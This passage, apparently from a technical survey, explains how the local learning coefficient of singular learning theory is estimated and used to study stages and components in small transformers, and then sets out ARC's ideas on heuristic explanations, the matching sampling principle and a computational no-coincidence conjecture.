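The factor nβ follows from the volume law. If we ignore the logarithm, settings with an excess loss close to ε have a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the distribution weights them by e^(−nβε). Their average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The average is 1/(2nβ) for the loss u², which gives λ = 1/2, and 1/(4nβ) for u⁴, which gives λ = 1/4.

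A larger nβ confines the draws to smaller rises in loss. With β = 1, the rise would be about λ/n, small enough for chance differences between the training loss and the true loss to distort the estimate. A smaller β flattens, or tempers, the posterior, so the draws explore larger rises. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. Watanabe had proved that, with this β, this kind of estimate is right on average as n grows. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so a solution with an LLC of 1,000 would show an average rise of about 0.014 nats.

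The localisation strength γ acts like a spring that pulls the draws back to w*. Watanabe's proof assumes a bounded region instead of a spring, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ. A stiff spring certainly hides some of the geometry. If the loss rises as hu² in some direction, that direction should add 1/2 to the LLC, whatever the value of h. With the spring, it adds

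½ × 1/(1 + γ/(2nβh)),

which is close to zero when h is far below γ/(2nβ). With γ = 1 and a million examples, this threshold is about 0.000007. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) samples from the same kind of distribution to make related measurements on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. It uses nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, which puts the threshold at about 83. Sampling at such different settings measures different things.

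### Langevin sampling

The usual way to draw the settings is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (s/2)[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √s ξ,

where s is the step size, L_B the loss on a small random batch and ξ a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The gradient pushes the parameters downhill, the spring pulls them towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Over many small steps, the chain should visit each setting about as often as p(w) requires. A step costs roughly as much as a step of ordinary training. Users discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.

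The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain stays too close to w* and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or overflows. Estimates can also be negative when the chain finds a lower loss than the one at w*, which may mean that training had not reached a minimum.

Using small batches also loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling, as Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at each step and corrects numerical errors. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the results from the two samplers agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000.

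### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks provide a test at larger scale, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and sampled up to a million training examples from each. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across this range. They were also accurate when the chain started from a solution found by SGD instead of the parameters that generated the data.

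This test was less strict than it looks. Some chains diverged, and Lau and colleagues report 54 runs at the largest size, compared with 93 or more at every smaller size. Aoyagi's formula also gives the smallest LLC among the solutions, while the experiment used a randomly chosen solution. In the 2×2 example, the test could therefore compare an estimate of 2 with a "true" value of 3/2.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed the second problem by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They then compared five samplers. In small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, where the parameters have the most freedom. Those solutions matter most in singular learning theory. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients, overestimated the LLC at typical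 solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

In larger networks, the LLC could be calculated only at the most degenerate solutions. There, RMSProp-SGLD and a similar adaptive method did best, giving accurate results over a wider range of step sizes. Plain SGLD could also reach an average error near zero, but at those step sizes a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Ranking networks by LLC was easier than estimating the values accurately, as the adaptive samplers ranked pairs of networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

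Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a small language model. No one knows the true values, so they could check the estimates only for consistency. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves across step sizes and failed obviously when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

No theorem explains why local sampling works as well as it does. The standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit when N > 1. In practice, the chains do not travel far. In Lau and colleagues' largest runs, 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ would let the noise alone move a weight by only about 0.03, whereas the pull towards the starting point, with strength γ = 1, would allow a spread of about 1. The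 chain's length therefore restricted it more than the pull did. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines the region a chain explores is a central open question.

Deep linear networks also lack the kind of degeneracy found at the minimum of the loss u⁴. In these networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent conditions that the least constrained solutions near w* must satisfy. Minimising u⁴ imposes one condition, u = 0, but λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A sampler that works on deep linear networks may therefore still fail to detect this degeneracy, and networks with non-linear units may have many solutions with it.

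For some non-linear networks, theory gives an upper limit on the learning coefficient, so any estimate above it is wrong. Kurumadani describes a rule for calculating this limit. In the earlier example, the network has ten tanh units with one input and one output, and the correct function is zero. Expanding a·tanh(bx) in powers of x gives terms in ab, ab³, ab⁵ and so on, and each kind of term must sum to zero across the units. Each of these conditions uses up as many incoming weights as its power of b, so the first four use 1, 3, 5 and 7. The ten incoming weights therefore cover the first three conditions and a seventh of the fourth. That makes 3 1/7 conditions, and the limit is half of this, 11/7, which is the value of λ given earlier. Each hidden unit that the correct function does need adds half its number of weights to the limit, as in a regular model. The rule assumes that the activation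 function is smooth and that the network can reproduce the source exactly. The second assumption is doubtful for photographs or text.

### Image classifiers and a small language model

Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of networks for which the true value is unknown. A network with 1.86 million parameters, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, had an estimated LLC of around 1,000. If that were its true λ, the λ/n law would give a generalisation error of about 0.017 nats, compared with 15.5 nats for a regular model with as many parameters. Training with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to seek regions of low free energy, gave lower LLCs than ordinary SGD. In a transformer with 3.4 million parameters, the LLC was again a tiny fraction of the parameter count and varied little over ten training runs.

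However, the absolute values are uncertain. On the digits, the chains ran for only 400 steps with γ = 100, well above the range of 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend for troublesome chains. For networks like these, they consider comparisons between LLCs obtained with the same sampler settings more useful than the absolute values.

They made such comparisons for ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, varying one optimiser setting at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds.

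| Setting varied | Range | Change that lowered the LLC | Test accuracy after that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Higher | Higher |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Smaller | Higher |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Higher | Higher |

Momentum carries part of each update into the next. The LLC differed between these networks even though most of them reached a training loss of about zero. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC. For that experiment, Lau and colleagues left the weight penalty out of the loss they sampled with, so that they used the same loss for every network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise uses a fixed loss to compare models trained with different settings.

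### Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior

Even a perfectly measured LLC would not be enough to explain why these classifiers generalise, because the λ/n law describes a Bayesian learner and they were trained with SGD. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning.

SGD resembles Langevin sampling, but its noise comes from the choice of batch. This noise is stronger in some directions than in others and disappears when the network fits every example exactly, whereas Langevin noise never stops, so a chain can eventually leave any solution. SGD also starts from a particular point and runs for a limited number of steps.

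These differences can change the outcome. For the earlier loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the posterior comes to favour w = 1 over w = −1, but gradient descent with small steps from any point below −1/3 ends at −1, however long it runs. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that, in general, the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity.

There are also arguments that SGD is roughly Bayesian. *Math for AI safety* cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape and concludes that it behaves like a tempered posterior limited to the regions it can reach. Wilson cites experiments that also support this view, in which randomly drawn networks with a low loss did about as well as trained ones. But SGD could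 still miss the solution on which the posterior concentrates, because that solution may be out of reach.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Chen, Lau and colleagues, is an early direct comparison of jumps during training with Bayesian phase transitions. The toy model compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. During training, it jumps between recognisable arrangements of the features. By the free energy formula, such a jump can have a Bayesian counterpart if the new arrangement has a lower loss and a higher λ. All the jumps that Chen and colleagues observed fitted this pattern, and their free-energy calculations gave evidence for several of the corresponding Bayesian transitions.

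This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Gradient descent lowers the loss in any case, so only the rise in λ was informative. The simple pattern also leaves out the constant terms in the free energy. Even if SGD and the posterior pass through the same solutions, they may do so for different reasons.

The question remains open in later work. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes growing empirical evidence that SGD also finds solutions that are more singular, and that networks generalise better when they move to them at a similar loss. Its analysis keeps the dataset fixed and lets the learning rate shrink, whereas Watanabe's theory lets the dataset grow. The difference matters for networks that memorise, because they can be at a minimum of the training loss without being near a minimum of the true loss, and the LLC is defined only at a minimum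 of the true loss.

### Complexity and test error

There is fairly good evidence that LLC estimates can rank solutions by complexity, at least in deep linear networks. Complexity here is relative to a particular network, as in Murfet's reply to Skalse, and differs from complexity in the everyday sense. For example, in a one-parameter model that Lau and colleagues constructed, a random lookup table has a lower LLC (1/16) than the identity function (1/2).

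A lower LLC does not always mean lower test error. In the toy model, the LLC rose as the network improved, whereas the ResNet classifiers with lower LLCs did better on new images. Both results fit the theory, in which test loss depends on L + λ/n, where L is the expected loss of the solution. A solution with a higher λ can still have a lower test loss if its L is sufficiently lower. The LLC alone can rank solutions by test loss only when they have the same L.

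The ResNet experiments come closer to such a comparison because most of the networks had the same training loss. But changing the learning rate, for example, could have affected the LLC and the accuracy independently. The experiments also measured test accuracy rather than the test loss in the λ/n law, and they show the direction of the effect but don't test its predicted size. Lau and colleagues write that they don't know whether the link with generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) says that earlier work had established the relationship only empirically.

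PAC-Bayes bounds might also explain the correlation, and they don't require SGD to be Bayesian. Apart from the factor nβ, the estimator measures how much the training loss rises when the weights are randomly perturbed. Lau and colleagues point out that PAC-Bayes measures of flatness do the same with a simpler distribution of perturbations. PAC-Bayes bounds hold however training found the solution, so a network may generalise because it tolerates large perturbations. But these bounds apply to the average error of the perturbed networks, not the error of the trained network, and Lau and colleagues did not calculate a bound from their estimates.

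A stricter test would follow the LLC in a single network whose test loss improves long after it has fitted its training data, as happens in grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the LLC tracks the onset of generalisation in grokking.

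## What internal structure does singular learning theory find?

The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner can jump from a simple solution to a more accurate and more complex one. Researchers at Timaeus proposed that ordinary training builds a network's structure in similar stages. The network would stay near one solution, then develop new structure as its loss fell and its LLC rose. Flat stretches in the LLC curve would mark the boundaries between stages.

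### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in two networks. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. The second had about 50,000 parameters and performed linear regression. Each input sequence contained example pairs (x, y) with y = t·x plus noise, and the network had to predict the next y. The hidden vector t changed from sequence to sequence.

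Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the smoothed curve levelled off. This gave five stages for each network. They then searched for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with the stages.

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Predictions came close to bigram statistics (how often each token follows the current one) |
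| | 900–6,500 | Token positions began to matter, and common phrases of three or four tokens became easier to predict |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
| | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predictions settled near zero, the best guess without looking at the examples |
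| | 1,000–40,000 | The network learned to use the examples |
| | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Predictions got worse for unusually large x, and many normalisation weights went to zero |
| | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

Previous-token heads and induction heads are part of a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose "the cat" has appeared earlier and the current token is "the". A previous-token head has recorded, at the position of "cat", that the token before it was "the". An induction head attends to a position with that record and makes "cat" more likely as the next token.

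The behavioural checks did not use the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues measured, for example, how strongly each head attended to the previous token, and how much the loss rose when they removed the information about token positions. Other training runs gave similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues chose the checks after finding the boundaries, and a network changes in so many ways during training that a search will usually find some change in any long stretch. The induction circuit is the most convincing case, because other researchers had already described it. Even there, the boundaries don't mark the very start of the circuit's formation, since the heads involved began to read each other's output between steps 900 and 6,500.

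The LLC also fell in some stages, between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and between steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression network. These falls don't fit a simple progression towards more complex solutions. The free energy formula allows them, because a lower λ at the same loss means a lower free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. They suspect that the vanishing normalisation weights are partly responsible in the regression network, since its output stopped depending on many parameters.

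### A general solution that fades

A network can also learn a solution that generalises and later lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a similar regression task but drew the hidden vector t from a fixed list of M vectors. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, using values of M from 1 to 32,768 and also an unlimited supply of vectors.

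There are two good ways to solve this task. Ridge regression estimates t from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the earlier inputs, Y holds the earlier outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. It works just as well for vectors that are not on the list. The alternative is to memorise the list and average its vectors, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples. For any finite list, this has a lower expected loss on the training source, but it does worse on new vectors.

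Networks trained with 128 vectors or fewer ended up close to the memorising solution. Those trained with 16 to 128 vectors first moved towards ridge regression, so their error on new vectors fell and then rose again. Networks trained with 362 or more reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the same trade-off between loss and complexity that makes a Bayesian learner switch solutions. With a longer list, memorising has a smaller advantage in loss and should have a higher LLC, which delays the switch. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks did rise with M, and it exceeded the ridge networks' LLC from about the list length where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. The estimate stopped rising once the list was longer than 32 vectors, which may mean that these networks had memorised the list only approximately.

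The trade-off can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that every network would eventually memorise its list. Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons why networks with long lists never switched, including too little training and limited capacity. Storage alone is unlikely to have prevented the switch, since a list of 362 vectors with eight entries each contains 2,896 numbers, about 0.1% of the network's parameter count. However, the network must also compare every vector with the examples.

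### Measuring one component at a time

The LLC of a whole network can show when something changed, but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the parameters, the data or both. If V is a component, such as one attention head, and q′ is a chosen kind of data, the refined LLC is

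λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0.

Here vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of V for which the loss on q′ is within ε of its value at w*, with all other parameters fixed. Wang and colleagues estimate it by running the usual Langevin sampler, but they update only V and compute the loss on q′.

The network y = a·tanh(bx) from earlier shows what this measures. Suppose the correct function is zero and the solution is a = 0, b = 1. The refined LLC is 1/2 for a and 0 for b, because changing b has no effect while a is zero. At another solution, a = b = 0, each weight has a refined LLC of 0, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2, so the refined LLCs of the parts don't always add up to the LLC of the whole.

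Wang and colleagues applied the method to the same 3-million-parameter language model. They had already sorted its 16 heads by behaviour into two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and eleven others. They called these eleven multigram heads because disabling them mostly harmed the prediction of common phrases, including phrases with gaps.

The heads' refined LLCs followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only these curves produced the same groups as sorting the heads by behaviour. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC had memorised more phrases, while those with a lower one did simpler tasks such as induction or matching brackets.

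The two induction heads ended training with almost the same refined LLC, but when it was measured on computer code, one head had a much higher value than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at the examples where the model's predictions worsened most. The examples for this head involved more punctuation and syntax than those for the other.

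Wang and colleagues also found a circuit they had not known about. They measured the refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which could predict only simple phrases. In the first-layer multigram heads, these values fell sharply during training relative to those on ordinary text. This suggested that the heads had stopped predicting some simple phrases and started supplying information to the second layer instead. To test this, they removed the first-layer heads' contribution from the input to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at about the predicted point in training. By the end of training, the effect on unnested brackets was small.

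Wang and colleagues trust only the order of the estimates, not their exact values. Simpler tools could also do some of the sorting. The harm from disabling each head was enough to identify the previous-token heads, the current-token head and one induction head. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, partly separated the types in the first layer but was ambiguous in the second.

### Susceptibilities

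The refined LLC requires a separate measurement for each kind of data. A susceptibility instead measures how a component's local posterior average responds to a small shift in the data distribution. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replace a small fraction h of the training distribution q with other data q′, so that the new distribution is (1 − h)q + hq′. For a component C, let φ_C be the rise in loss when C's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The susceptibility is

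χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ_C⟩/∂h at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L).

The angle brackets denote an average over the local posterior, Cov is the covariance under that posterior, and L′ and L are the losses on q′ and q. The covariance appears because the new data change the exponent of the posterior by −nβh(L′ − L). Researchers can therefore estimate the response from samples of the original posterior, without retraining the network. Replacing L′ with the loss on a single token y after a context x gives the susceptibility for that token.

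Suppose a component has one weight v, the average loss is v² and the loss on a particular token is cv², ignoring constants. The formula gives χ = −(c − 1)/(2n²β²). If c is greater than 1, the token's loss depends on v more than the average loss does, and χ is negative. More tokens like it would keep v closer to 0. If c is negative, moving v away from 0 makes the token more likely, so the component was making it less likely, and χ is positive.

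After subtracting each component's average, Baker and colleagues accordingly interpret negative values as a sign that the component helps to predict a token, and positive values as a sign that it suppresses the token. But in the example, χ is also positive when c is between 0 and 1, where the component helps to predict the token but less than usual, so a positive value alone can't establish suppression.

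They calculated susceptibilities for every head of the same language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately, to find the combinations of heads whose susceptibilities vary together most.

| Pattern in the tokens | Heads involved | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
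| Boundaries between words | All heads, in the same direction | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Repeated sequences versus word endings | The induction circuit against all other heads | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Closing brackets, among others | Five heads, three of them known to match brackets | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The second pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. The calculation used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit, but the team could recognise the circuit because they already knew its members. In an unfamiliar network, researchers might overlook a pattern that accounts for less than 2% of the variance. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the method's main limitation.

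### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network's components, the calculation can also run in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect the posterior averages of several components in a vector μ and the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each component and a column for each training example. Apart from a constant factor, a small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the averages by dμ = χ dh. For a desired change, they use

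dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This gives the smallest reweighting that produces the desired change, or comes as close to it as possible.

They first tried to control the induction circuit. They scored training tokens by the repetition pattern that Baker and colleagues had found, multiplied the loss on the strongest examples by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and more strongly than with 1. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The examples chosen using susceptibilities were suitable, but the outcome is not very surprising, since training does little to teach a network to continue repeated sequences if errors on them never add to the loss. As a side effect, the multiplier of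 0 also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

The other experiment is more informative because the network could solve its training task perfectly in two ways. The task, which Li and colleagues had studied before, was to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. A network could therefore check the nesting or just compare the two counts. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since its accuracy is close to 1 if it learned the nesting rule and close to 0 if it learned the counting rule.

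Both rules have the same training loss, so by the free energy formula the network should learn the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models to find examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. "Almost nested" sequences were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences had two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their closing brackets tended to come too early. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them gives no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

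| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" sequences | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" sequences | Fell for both rules, more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences moved the models towards nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had designed these sequences to raise the LLC of the counting rule, but the LLC fell for both rules. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes.

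In both cases, more models learned the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. This supports the idea that the LLC affects which solution training finds. It is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing networks because Wang and Murfet changed the training data. But the extra examples also changed the gradients at every step, so they may have affected the outcome in a way unrelated to the posterior.

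### Does the geometry show what a network computes?

One objection to this work is that a change in geometry shows that something formed but not what it computes. The LLC is a single number, and very different functions can have the same LLC. Hoogland and colleagues accept that researchers still have to interpret the changes it reveals. In their experiments, other measurements provided the evidence that a stage involved bigrams or induction heads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about classifiers that read information from a network's activations. They caution that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

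Susceptibilities partly answer the objection, because they give a value for every combination of component and token. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates 780,000 vectors of these values for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and finds interpretable clusters, such as tokens that begin or end sentences and patterns from mathematics or code. According to Wang and Murfet, half of the clusters match features that researchers had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many rarely active features. This agreement makes it less likely that the clusters are an artefact of the sampling.

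Wang and Murfet's more theoretical reply starts from the hypothesis that the shape of the local posterior encodes the network's algorithm. For example, if a change in one weight can make up for a change in another, that is evidence of how the two work together. The hypothesis may be right, but these experiments did not recover an algorithm from geometry alone. The susceptibilities identified the heads of the induction circuit and the tokens that engage them, but researchers learned how one head records the previous token and another searches for it by studying attention. In the bracket task, researchers already knew both rules.

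The geometric methods can still help researchers find unexpected structure, such as the circuit for nested brackets. But knowing which tokens a head responds to is not enough to calculate the network's output.

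## What would count as an explanation of a network, according to ARC?

An explanation that meets the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard would let us deduce a network's average behaviour without sampling, but people need not be able to follow it. ARC's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* describes explanations written in a formal language. They could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and an algorithm would use them to estimate averages.

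### Presuming independence

ARC starts from the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are related. Suppose each input to a circuit is a fair coin toss, and the circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all ones, so treating the pairs as unrelated gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 1/8 because the pairs share x₂, and once someone points this out, we can correct the estimate.

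ARC has called arguments of this kind heuristic explanations. Unlike proofs, they are always open to revision. ARC thinks proofs are unworkable for large networks, because a proof would have to account for every way the parts could interact, including interactions that make no difference in practice.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a detector classes a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only ran the network and counted catastrophes would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate their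 probabilities separately, from about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

Three million runs is a bare minimum. In a million runs, a one-in-a-million event happens once on average and often not at all, so about three-quarters of the time at least one of the three counts would be zero. An estimate with a typical error of 17% would take about 300 million runs, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸. A mistake about the structure could cause a much larger error. If the three conditions had an unnoticed common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

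### Deducing an average instead of inferring it

The three-event calculation still uses samples for each condition. ARC wants to deduce the whole answer from the network's weights. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 random inputs and get 1 every time. If we treat those inputs as representative, we estimate an average of 1. A deductive estimator gives 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because nothing in the known structure connects the 100 inputs to the others. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can't give the right answer without it.

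Refusing to extrapolate sometimes gives a better estimate, though it can look perverse. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, considers the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about a billion of them. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and their scores add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average score as 40/1,000 = 0.04. A deductive estimator treats both scores as equally likely and different numbers' scores as unrelated, so it adds nothing for the unchecked numbers and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the scores behave like coin tosses, which nobody has proved, the true average is about 0.00003 from zero, and the deductive estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

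### The matching sampling principle

Sampling works whatever the network's structure, whereas a deductive estimate can be badly wrong if it leaves out a relation. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that a good enough explanation removes this disadvantage. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) traces the conjecture to Neyman and colleagues (2025), and the broader question of how to estimate deductively to Christiano and colleagues (2022).

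In a first version, the MSP claims that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation, that together satisfy two limits for any tolerance ε:

running time ≤ C × (1/ε²) × (time to run the network once),

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε²σ².

Here C is a constant and σ² is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. The explanation's length can be at most a constant multiple of the number of parameters. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its answer.

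The two limits match what sampling achieves. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε²σ². With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 0.005 for an output that is 0 or 1 equally often.

*Competing with sampling* defends the conjecture with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis suggests 50%. Ten thousand samples would be enough to detect the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap of one percentage point can't be due to chance, so the circuit must have some structure that causes it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same input, as in the example with x₂, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90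 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

The second possibility also shows why ARC claims only to match sampling. If there is time for only 512 runs, sampling has a typical error of about 0.022. The estimator can check 512 of the 1,024 cases and count each of the others as one half, which only halves the typical error, to about 0.011. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit, but the MSP does not guarantee them.

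### Why the explanation can't just state the answer

This first version has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the true average, which the estimator would simply copy. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. The error limit becomes

average over c of (estimate − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × (average over c of σ²(c)).

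If c has 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible questions. An explanation the size of a million-parameter network is too small to store all the answers, so it has to describe something that helps answer most of the questions. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every c, because c could encode an arbitrary program, and the explanation can't contain advice about a program that nobody has chosen yet.

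An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In what ARC calls the "train and explain" version, a training algorithm uses random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, to produce a network. An explaining algorithm receives the same choices and must produce the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error limit then applies on average over those choices as well as over c. In practice, the explaining algorithm would monitor training and add to the explanation whenever the network acquired new structure.

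ARC wants to start explaining a network before training ends, because the finished weights may not be enough to explain it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless, but someone who observed the training might have seen the structure form. An explanation built during training can also record facts that would be impossible to justify from the weights alone. For example, it can report that training tried many random networks and kept the one with the strangest average.

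The weakest point in all these versions is the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. *Competing with sampling* suggests a rule of thumb, though not an entirely correct one, that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View* has a better description, that a mechanistic estimator never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule applies to individual neurons, the network's final output and anything else calculated from the network. An estimator can still choose at random which cases to check.

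This word matters because ordinary sampling meets every other requirement of the MSP without explaining the network. So nobody can prove or refute the general conjecture as it stands. Researchers can instead take a particular kind of network, propose an estimator that everyone agrees is deductive, and compare its error and running time with those of sampling.

### Must every surprising pattern have a reason?

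The MSP depends on the older idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

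The circuits act on 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit shuffled its inputs at random, about 1,024 of these million would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for the obvious reason that final zeros become ones.

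ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. It accepts every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a further assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. ARC writes that a refutation might cause it to lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense, and to change direction.

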